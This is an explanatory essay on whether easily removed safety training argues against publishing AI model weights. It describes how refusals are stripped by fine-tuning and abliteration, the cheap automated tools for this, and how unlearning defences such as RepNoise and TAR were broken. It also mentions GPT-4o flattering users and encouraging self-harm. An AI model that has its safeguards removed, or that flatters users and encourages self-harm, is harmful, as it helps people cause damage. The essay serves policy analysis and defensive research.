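# Removable safeguards as an argument against releasing AI model weights

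## The argument and the terms it uses

Open-weight AI models are those whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before publishing, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but since 2023 researchers have repeatedly shown that anyone with the weights can undo that training cheaply. Some of those researchers concluded that developers should stop publishing the weights of powerful models. Their argument is unusually broad because removing a model's refusals for one kind of request tends to remove them for nearly all kinds, whereas most worries about AI misuse concern a single field, such as malware or biological weapons. Sceptics reply that removing refusals harms nobody by itself, and that someone still has to show what people can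 do with the altered model that they could not do before.

### Weights, capabilities and refusals

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the finished set of numbers is, for practical purposes, the model.

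The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, through examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Capabilities therefore mostly come before refusals, though the report notes that developers now get a growing share of their capability gains from post-training too.

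Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is a well-documented example of this sequence. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the developers deliberately left toxic text in the pre-training data, partly so that people could later adapt the model to tasks such as detecting hate speech. They then dealt with the consequences in post-training. They collected demonstrations of safe answers, then trained a second model to score answers for safety and used its scores to reward the first. Finally, they trained the first model on the safer answers it gave when a prompt told it to be responsible. On a standard test of toxic output, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the largest chat version 0.01%.

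That is a huge change in behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the training changed what the model *could* produce. Meta's developers wrote that they had tried to "diminish any capabilities" the model might offer for purposes such as bioterrorism or cybercrime. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, gives the now common view that refusal training is a thin layer of behaviour over knowledge that stays in the weights. If that is right, someone who can edit the weights only needs to remove that layer and doesn't need to teach the model anything dangerous.

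### What a downloader receives

The alternative to open-weight release is a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's service while the weights stay private. A user sends a prompt to the developer's servers and gets a response. Some developers offer only a chat application, others let customers send requests from their own software, and a few also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour.

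*The Open-Weight Problem* lists three useful properties of hosted models: the company can monitor them, it can put guardrails on them, and users can't modify them. The third doesn't fully hold when the host sells fine-tuning. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Such a host can still inspect what customers train on and withdraw the service, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights.

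A developer that hosts its model without releasing the weights can also withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI took down its own copy, every other copy would still work.

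A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, and developers use four kinds that behave very differently once the weights are public.

Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are included in the download. The downloader can then alter these refusals by fine-tuning or by abliteration, which means editing the weights to suppress the internal signal that the refusals depend on.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. A downloader gets them only if the developer publishes them along with the weights. Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, and a downloader can run the model without switching them on. They are still worth publishing for the many people who build honest products and want the filters to work.

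Monitoring and account bans don't transfer at all. A host can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns and cut people off. When someone runs a model on their own machine there is no account to ban, and the developer sees nothing. (A cloud company that rents out access to an open-weight model could do its own monitoring, but a determined user can go elsewhere or run the model at home.)

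The fourth kind of safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training begins, so that the model never learns it. This safeguard does reach the downloader, who has nothing to switch off and would have to supply the missing knowledge from another source. It is the main reason to be careful with an early claim in *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) that safety fine-tuning is the only safeguard left once the weights are out. The claim was fair for Llama 2 but may not hold for a model whose developer filtered the data with misuse in mind.

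### The argument in six steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, the case against release goes like this:

1. Anyone who holds the released weights can remove the safety training cheaply.
2. Removal leaves the model's capabilities largely intact.
3. This holds in every domain of misuse.
4. Hosted models keep safeguards that work appreciably better.
5. So release makes the model available without safeguards for every use.
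6. So developers or governments should restrict release.

The first two premises are claims that researchers can test, and have tested, with methods that cost very little. The third is slipperier than it looks, because "this holds" can mean two things. Researchers normally measure removal with a refusal benchmark, a list of harmful instructions sorted into categories such as hacking, harassment and weapons, and they count how often the model declines. When the count falls to nearly zero in all the categories, the model has stopped refusing across the board. Whether it is any good at hacking or weapons is something a count of refusals can't settle. In the forum post *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish gave an unintentionally funny illustration. They asked their smallest altered Llama 2 for a step-by-step plan by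 which an AI could kill everyone. It produced ten steps, and the second was "Develop a Plan". The model was perfectly willing. (Their largest model did give a clearer answer, so size matters here, but clearer is still some way from usable.)

The argument needs premise 4 to show that releasing a model's weights affects how much misuse occurs. If people could misuse hosted models just as easily, restricting release would do little more than shift the misuse to them. Unlike the first three premises, premise 4 isn't needed for step 5, because a model can lack safeguards whatever its hosted competitors are like.

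The real gap is between steps 5 and 6. Step 5 describes what is available to whom, step 6 recommends a policy, and nothing in the first four premises connects them. A word processor is available without safeguards for every use, including writing ransom notes, and nobody proposes to restrict word processors for that reason. To reach step 6, the argument needs a further premise about harm. People who make the argument rely on one of two such premises, sometimes without stating it.

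On the multiplier reading, removability matters only in proportion to the harm a model can cause in particular domains. Someone who wants to restrict a release has to name a domain and show that the model without its safeguards would make people significantly more able to do damage there than they already are by other means, and that working safeguards would have prevented some of that damage. For any domain, let *h* be the harm that the model would add without safeguards, and let *s* be the share of that harm, between 0 and 1, that intact safeguards would stop. The harm from removing the safeguards is then *s* × *h* in that domain, and the total is the sum over all domains, which is zero if every *h* is zero.

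On the independent-reason reading, a developer who publishes something it can neither control nor recall takes on an additional risk, which counts against the release even when nobody has shown harm in any domain. That risk may be small, but the release still needs benefits large enough to outweigh it.

The two readings differ on a weak model whose refusals are easy to remove. In *Badllama 3* (2024), researchers stripped the refusals from Llama 3 8B, a small model, in one minute on a single graphics chip. Suppose a developer publishes a model of about that strength today, when far more capable models are already free to download, and careful testing finds nothing harmful that people could do only with its help. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are then about as true as they could be. The ease of removing the refusals is still a reason against the release on the independent-reason reading, but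 it is no reason at all on the multiplier reading, even if removal took one second.

The two readings disagree only about what remains of the argument against release when the harm really does look negligible. Both count against releasing a model that could plainly help someone cause mass casualties, so a person's view of the most dangerous models reveals little about which reading they hold. Uncertainty alone doesn't separate the readings either. Gade and colleagues observed in *BadLlama* that researchers often discover new capabilities in a model months after its release, and a defender of the multiplier reading can accept that by putting some probability on a higher *h*.

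### The dispute over Llama 2

The argument took its present form in October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2. According to Gade and colleagues, Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage of safety training alone and spent months on red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its faults. Llama 2's developers acknowledged that not everyone who uses AI has good intentions. They also argued that openness would let more people examine the technology, spread expertise beyond the large companies, and allow small businesses to build on a model they could never afford to train.

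A small group connected with Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, spent under $200 fine-tuning Meta's chat models until they almost never refused, and published the results in several overlapping papers and posts. In their forum post, Lermen and his co-authors objected that Meta describes its safety training and red-teaming at length but "fails to discuss the basic threat model" of someone deliberately reversing that training after release. Gade and colleagues made the same objection in *BadLlama*.

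Meta's account of its release strategy partly supports the critics. It lists a licence, an acceptable use policy, sample code for basic safety checks on inputs and outputs, and a guide to responsible use. These measures help well-meaning downloaders, but none of them physically prevents misuse. The critics could have made a stronger case, because Meta also published the Llama 2 base models, which had never been through safety training. Meta's developers advised taking extra precautions before deploying those models. According to the forum post, most of the "uncensored" versions already in circulation started from the base model, so their makers had no refusals to remove.

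The critics' experiments were much the same, but their recommendations varied from one document to the next. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) presented cheap removal as "making a case against open-sourcing model weights". The forum post urged Meta to reconsider its policy, on the principle that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." Taken by itself, that principle is a pure statement of the independent-reason reading, since it doesn't mention harm. The rest of the post discusses harm a good deal, though mostly the harm that future models might do. The paper version is milder still. In a revision that cites studies from 2024, Lermen and colleagues granted that current models posed only limited misuse risks and rested their case on more dangerous models to come. They asked developers to evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights, but did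 not ask them to withhold the weights.

Readers of the forum post almost immediately raised the argument's missing premise, that a model without safeguards makes more harm possible than existing tools already do. One reader, who agreed that publishing weights was reckless, asked how much worse an altered Llama 2 was than the public GPT-3.5 service, since anyone could get ransomware code from a hosted model by inventing an innocent pretext. One of the researchers answered that hosted models would probably become able to detect such pretexts, while anyone could always fine-tune an open model to be unsafe again. Another reader said that current models only repeated what was already on the internet, where recipes for drugs and explosives were easier to find.

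Both readers were asking about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond hosted models, models already public and older technology. The researchers had applied the same idea to a possible leak of their own altered models. They wrote that the added harm would depend on which comparable models were already public, and they judged the danger of direct misuse to be low because uncensored versions of Llama 2 were circulating. Yang and colleagues had independently undone the safety training of smaller models with only 100 examples, but they still supported open release, provided that developers filtered their training data and worked on safeguards that are harder to remove, as one of the Llama 2 critics explained in the comments.

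## How safety training comes off, and what remains

The critics of Llama 2 studied one company's models during one autumn, so their results left open whether Meta's safety training was unusually weak and whether later models would keep their refusals better. Three years of further experiments have mostly found that refusals are also easy to remove from other companies' models and from later ones, and have partly explained why. The evidence on what an altered model can still do is less clear.

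### Why refusals are fragile

The idea that refusals are a thin layer over knowledge the model keeps started as a claim about fine-tuning in general. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied networks on artificial tasks, which let them inspect the networks to see which abilities survived fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely changed the abilities themselves. The network usually learned a minimal adjustment on top of them, which the researchers call a wrapper, and this made an ability seem lost. A few steps of further training on a task that needed the ability brought it back.

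Artificial tasks are very different from a commercial chatbot, but studies of real language models point in the same direction. In one study described in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), safety training taught a model to bypass its capacity for toxic output but did not remove that capacity. In another, the weights that mattered for safety made up about 3% of the total and were separate from those that made the model useful. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, presents the wrapper account more cautiously, as a theory that several studies have proposed, and cites an experiment in which fine-tuning added new capabilities. It also reports that pretrained models resist forgetting, which makes it hard for any later training to delete dangerous knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review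 of research on the inner workings of models, still uses the wrapper account to explain why safety fine-tuning is fragile.

Ordinary further training can wear away a layer this thin. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the finding that fine-tuning can break a model's refusals even when the new training data contain nothing malicious. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork may make it refuse less, and may publish it without noticing. The paper analyses two remedies: mixing safety examples into the new data and keeping the new weights close to the old ones. Both rely on the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning, so neither hinders someone who wants to remove the refusals.

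As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they call a particular pattern across the numbers a "direction", which can be strong or weak at any moment. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 chat models and found in each a single direction that controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction, as abliteration does, made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

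Later work complicates this picture but does not suggest that refusals are harder to remove. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of non-compliance, from refusing to help with a crime to declining a question that lacks the necessary information. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions were often quite dissimilar. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests of every kind. Suppressing the safety direction made refusals collapse across several categories of harmful request at once. Removal is so general because safety refusals tend to disappear together. The models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

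Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments in which models kept an internal signal marking a request as harmful even when a cleverly worded prompt had suppressed the refusal. Safety training had connected that signal to refusal, and breaking the connection was enough to stop the models from refusing.

Has safety training got any tougher? The developer of one newer removal method says that the older ones increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests the models still refused after removal. With methods that suppress a refusal direction, the newer model kept anywhere from 1 percentage point fewer refusals to 37 points more. With the newer method, which doesn't look for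 a direction at all, the range ran from 26 points fewer to 34 points more. Some new releases did resist better, in other words, but there was no general trend, and in one family the apparent improvement came entirely from requests for malicious code. Young also gave every method the same limited search effort. A refusal that survived the test might not survive a more patient attacker. (Some developers now train models specifically to withstand tampering, which is a different matter from waiting for ordinary safety training to improve.)

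### From specialist work to a ten-minute job

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent only $200 removing the safety training from Llama 2. By 2024, stripping the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 cost less than $2.50. *Badllama 3* put the computing time for removal at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

At that price, money no longer stops anyone from removing safety training, and removal now takes less skill too. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and the software that people build on them, removal took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool automated it. In the 22 months before the tool appeared, people published about 89 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month,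 and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The Financial Times used the tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its May 2026 report, which ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The tests also included an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. Google told the newspaper that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models", which comes close to conceding premise 1. The Llama test was not a hard one, though. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, had already found that the unaltered 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied with dangerous requests far more often than related models did.

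Estimates of the number of altered models vary considerably. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News). 10a Labs searched for models altered by any method between January 2024 and March 2026, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. It used a single language model to sort the results, with no human check. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598. The totals differ because the searches did, but all three sources report a steep rise.

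Usage is harder to establish. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but one person or automated system can download a model many times, and a few very popular models pull the average up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made the tool that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that people had created more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. His own count of models is rather high compared with 10a Labs' count, which implies only about 1,500 new originals by *all* methods between the tool's release and early March. His total probably includes repackaged copies, or models that 10a Labs missed.

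### One skilled person and many users

Most people who use a model without refusals did not remove its safety training themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain why by classifying the people who might misuse a release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

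| Actor | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run existing models and use published tricks, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Carry out full fine-tuning and build complete systems around a model |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's own |

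Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them. A professional team can remove a model's safety training and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download like any other file. What the least skilled users can do therefore depends on the most skilled person willing to share their work.

10a Labs' findings closely fit this description. Of the people and groups who produced altered models, 61% published just one. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, many of which come in compressed formats that suit home computers. After 10a Labs collected its data, Hugging Face's second-largest redistributor disappeared from the site along with its models, but downstream copies continued to circulate. Altered models also reach people who do not know what a model's weights are. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing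 site GitHub that use or recommend such models, including Telegram chatbots that anybody can talk to. It classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, based on their stated purpose rather than on any harm they had done.

The number of those applications began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, as it became easier to download and run a ready-made model. This suggests that ease of copying matters at least as much as ease of removal, contrary to the usual emphasis on cost. If removal cost $10,000 instead of $2, one person willing to pay could still supply everyone else. A safeguard that deters 99 skilled people out of 100 may do little good if the last one publishes the result.

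Copying a model doesn't make it smaller, and very large models need far more memory than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. The altered models that people publish reflect this. About 41% of those in 10a Labs' survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards. A $400 laptop can run a small model, but small models are well short of the state of the art, although Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such a laptop is enough to strip a model's safeguards and that everybody can now operate "their own state-of-the-art model".

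Size is a weaker barrier than it looks, however, because people can rent what they can't own. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a refusal-free version of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 through an ordinary web browser. A customer of such a service needs neither the skill to alter the model nor a machine to run it. (The customer does depend on a host that could cut them off, which makes this a halfway house between a downloaded model and a hosted one.)

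### Measuring the safety gap

Premise 2 is that the capabilities survive. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the same FAR.AI study that found Llama 3.3 highly compliant. Their software removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning or abliteration and evaluates the model before and after. Their main case study covers five Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

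The toolkit measures knowledge and willingness separately. To test knowledge, the researchers used a published set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless, but they are a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or plan a cyberattack. Models rarely refuse them, and the toolkit records which of the four answers the model rates most likely, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. Models are also less likely to refuse when they have to reply with a letter, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) is named after this effect. To test willingness, the researchers generated more than 1,100 open-ended dangerous questions in the same fields, and another model judged whether each reply complied.

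The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed scores on the knowledge test, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Meta's safety training had made the models much less likely to answer without reducing their knowledge, as premise 2 predicts.

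To put a number on the gap, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the two results. If *a* is the share of knowledge questions that a model gets right and *c* is the share of dangerous requests that it complies with, its "effective dangerous capability" is *a* × *c*, and the safety gap is

(*a* × *c*) after removal − (*a* × *c*) before removal.

Since *a* barely changes, the gap is roughly *a* multiplied by the rise in compliance. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest, purely because the largest has more knowledge. The gap also widened with size in the actual experiments, including the smaller set of results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

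The product, however, stayed low for the original models at almost every size, because the bigger models knew more but still refused. A developer who tests only the intact version would therefore see little change in danger as its models grow, even though the stripped version becomes more dangerous. When the study appeared, Dombrowski and colleagues could find no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed.

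The gap is useful for comparing a model with a copy whose safeguards have been removed, or a small model with a large one, but these numbers don't measure amounts of danger. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. If it complied 95% of the time, its effective dangerous capability would be about 0.24, even if it knew nothing about biology. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as good at the dangerous questions as at the harmless ones, and the researchers warn that their measure is too high if it isn't. The gap is also not an estimate of *h*, the harm that a model would add without safeguards, because it doesn't account for what people could already do by other means.

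The 405-billion-parameter model was too big for the toolkit to alter on eight of Nvidia's H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips. The researchers fine-tuned a compressed version outside the toolkit, but they couldn't abliterate it at all. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, adds that they tried only two ways of removing safeguards and used small datasets, which may not bring out everything a model can do.

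Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want to keep the weights of frontier models private, partly because a safety evaluation of a released model does not carry over to copies that other people alter. The jump from 5% to 95% shows that this is right for tests of behaviour, but it is too strong for tests of knowledge, where the original model's score was a good guide to the stripped version's. A developer can therefore learn a lot about the altered copies before release by measuring what its model knows rather than only counting refusals.

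### What removal costs the model

Removing safety training can do some damage to a model's abilities, and the amount depends on the method and the task. Dombrowski and colleagues also had each model answer 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the replies. Fine-tuning to remove safety training typically lowered the grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Abliteration made almost no difference. The multiple-choice test had shown no such damage, so a model can keep its knowledge while getting noticeably worse at explaining it.

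Other tests of abliterated models give similar results when the questions mostly test recall. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Removing the refusal direction changed their scores by at most 2.1 points, and four of the six scored slightly higher afterwards, presumably because of noise.

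The damage is easier to see on harder problems. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that reason step by step before answering, using competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult logic puzzles. The altered models generally did worse, and the researchers suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with more general abilities. These results matter more than the trivia scores for judging serious misuse, because anyone attempting something difficult would want help with long chains of reasoning, which removal seems to damage most.

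Removing safety training can also change a model in ways that no test of ability would catch. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft study, gave original and abliterated models a betting task. The abliterated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Gemma also became less confident after the edit, while Qwen became more confident. The abliterated models are still usable, but they differ slightly from the originals in more than their refusals.

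### Compliance is not competence

Removing safety training directly affects only whether a model attempts a task, and even that change is less complete than advertisements for "uncensored" models imply. One survey that 10a Labs cites found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

A model that agrees to a harmful task may still fail at it. In an experiment Young reports, abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, altered coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

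Automated tests can also blur the distinction. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to dangerous prompts with incoherent text, and that the programs researchers use to judge safety are unreliable on such text. Their conclusions about how much fine-tuning had harmed safety changed with the benchmark and judge they used. Simpler methods that scan for stock refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that", can count a response as compliance even when it contains nothing useful.

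The press reports mostly show that altered models will answer harmful requests. The Financial Times describes models that answered questions about biological weapons and malware, but it doesn't say whether experts checked the answers. One of its examples was the lethal dose of a well-known poison, which is also in toxicology references. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended the automated removal tool to somebody planning scam calls. These reports are good evidence that people with bad intentions want such models, but not that the models gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

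Some kinds of harm, though, require little more than a model's compliance. The altered Gemma in the Financial Times tests wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, which takes no special expertise. A model that is quite wrong about chemistry can also encourage a lonely person to build a bomb. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he worried less about information than about encouragement, after watching altered models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build one.

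Removing safeguards only releases abilities the model already has, but someone with skill and money can also train it in the dangerous subject, which can add new ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compares the two on a set of harmless chemistry tasks. Removing safeguards by abliteration took a Llama model's average score from 0.87 to 0.81, and further training took it to 1.41. Testing a stripped model therefore gives only a lower bound on what the weights make possible. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight release by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. OpenAI tried to estimate this for gpt-oss in 2025 by training it for biological and cyber misuse.

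## Safeguards that are harder to remove

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the knowledge it was trained not to give out. Developers have therefore looked for safeguards that act on the knowledge itself. If such a safeguard survives tampering in even one domain, that counts against premise 3, because at least one use of the released model would still be safeguarded.

A developer can limit a dangerous capability in three ways, which differ in what someone who downloads the weights must do to restore it. Refusal training suppresses the capability, so the downloader only has to get the model to answer again. Unlearning tries to erase the capability after the main training phase. If it only hides the knowledge, the downloader has to revive it, which may take very little new data. Data filtering keeps the material out of pre-training, so the downloader has to find the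 missing knowledge and teach it to the model.

Casper and colleagues point out that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious. A useful measure of each method is therefore how much computing, data and skill it takes to defeat.

### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

The developers of several unlearning methods have claimed that their safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after the model has processed a small batch of examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked two of these claims on models that the developers had published.

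RepNoise and TAR both push a model's internal response to dangerous material towards random noise. RepNoise aims to stop a Llama 2 model from answering harmful questions, and its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of them after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. TAR aims to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from a Llama 3 model, and adds a further training stage meant to make the removal withstand attacks. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

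Both claims failed under small changes to the tests. Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks with the original code and data, but ran each one five times with some randomness, such as shuffling the training examples. In most of the set-ups they tried on RepNoise, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Before the attacks, the TAR model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice biology test, which is chance level. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three repeated attacks failed completely, but in the new runs each of the three raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the original Llama 3's score.

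An attacker can try five times and keep the best result, so a defence that works on average offers little protection. TAR's developers reported an average over their 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach using the same data.

Some of the other changes were just as trivial. The attacks became more reliable when the team replaced the developers' training program with a widely used standard one. On an early version of TAR, the team put the test questions into the model's usual chat format and read its whole answer instead of only the first letter. This raised the score from chance to over 45% without any change to the weights. A later version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

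Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on data with nothing dangerous in it. A mere 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning on the ordinary biology that TAR was supposed to preserve largely restored its score on the weapons-related test. Training data can't teach a model facts that it doesn't contain, so most of the knowledge must have been there all along. (Ordinary biology might help a model work out a few answers, but hardly enough to bring it most of the way back to the original's score.)

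Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but when outsiders attack, the best methods last for several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Attackers may not need fine-tuning at all. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026), a paper for the ICML conference, reports that simpler attacks on defences built to survive fine-tuning raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

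Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. This promise is modest but clear. Any rule that requires "durable" safeguards would similarly need to specify the attacks they must withstand.

The sweeping version of premise 1, that anyone with the weights can remove *any* safety training, is therefore close to true, even for training designed to resist removal. This doesn't mean they can as easily add back what a developer left out before training began.

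### Training a model without the dangerous material

The best evidence for data filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

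They measured the result with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and the history of bioterrorism, a harmless proxy like the one in the safety-gap study. To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. They then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter removed every match, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase that uses more specialist text. In a milder version, a second program checked the matches in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Even with the second program, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

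Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the biology test, so the models are weaker than other open models of their size.

A model can score 46% on this multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But the researchers warn that such a blunt filter, which discards a lot of harmless science, could have effects that standard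 tests miss.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the documents that had supplied the blocked terms, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models protected by the best post-training defences. The researchers also fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, much as Qi and colleagues had used harmless data. This soon disabled circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of that material, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

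An attack that disturbs a model's internal activity without changing its weights was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. It didn't work in the harder format, so the researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than any biology.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps is a large number only compared with the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing time. Several of them work at the AI Security Institute, which helped produce that study,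 so this is hardly a hostile estimate.

The figure applies only to an attacker who already has suitable data, and getting that data may be the real obstacle. The biology test and its companion sets reportedly cost over $200,000 to create, and their material was deliberately harmless. Someone building a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise, which would probably be hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main bottleneck, but they also say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a collection relates to the damage that fine-tuning on it can do.

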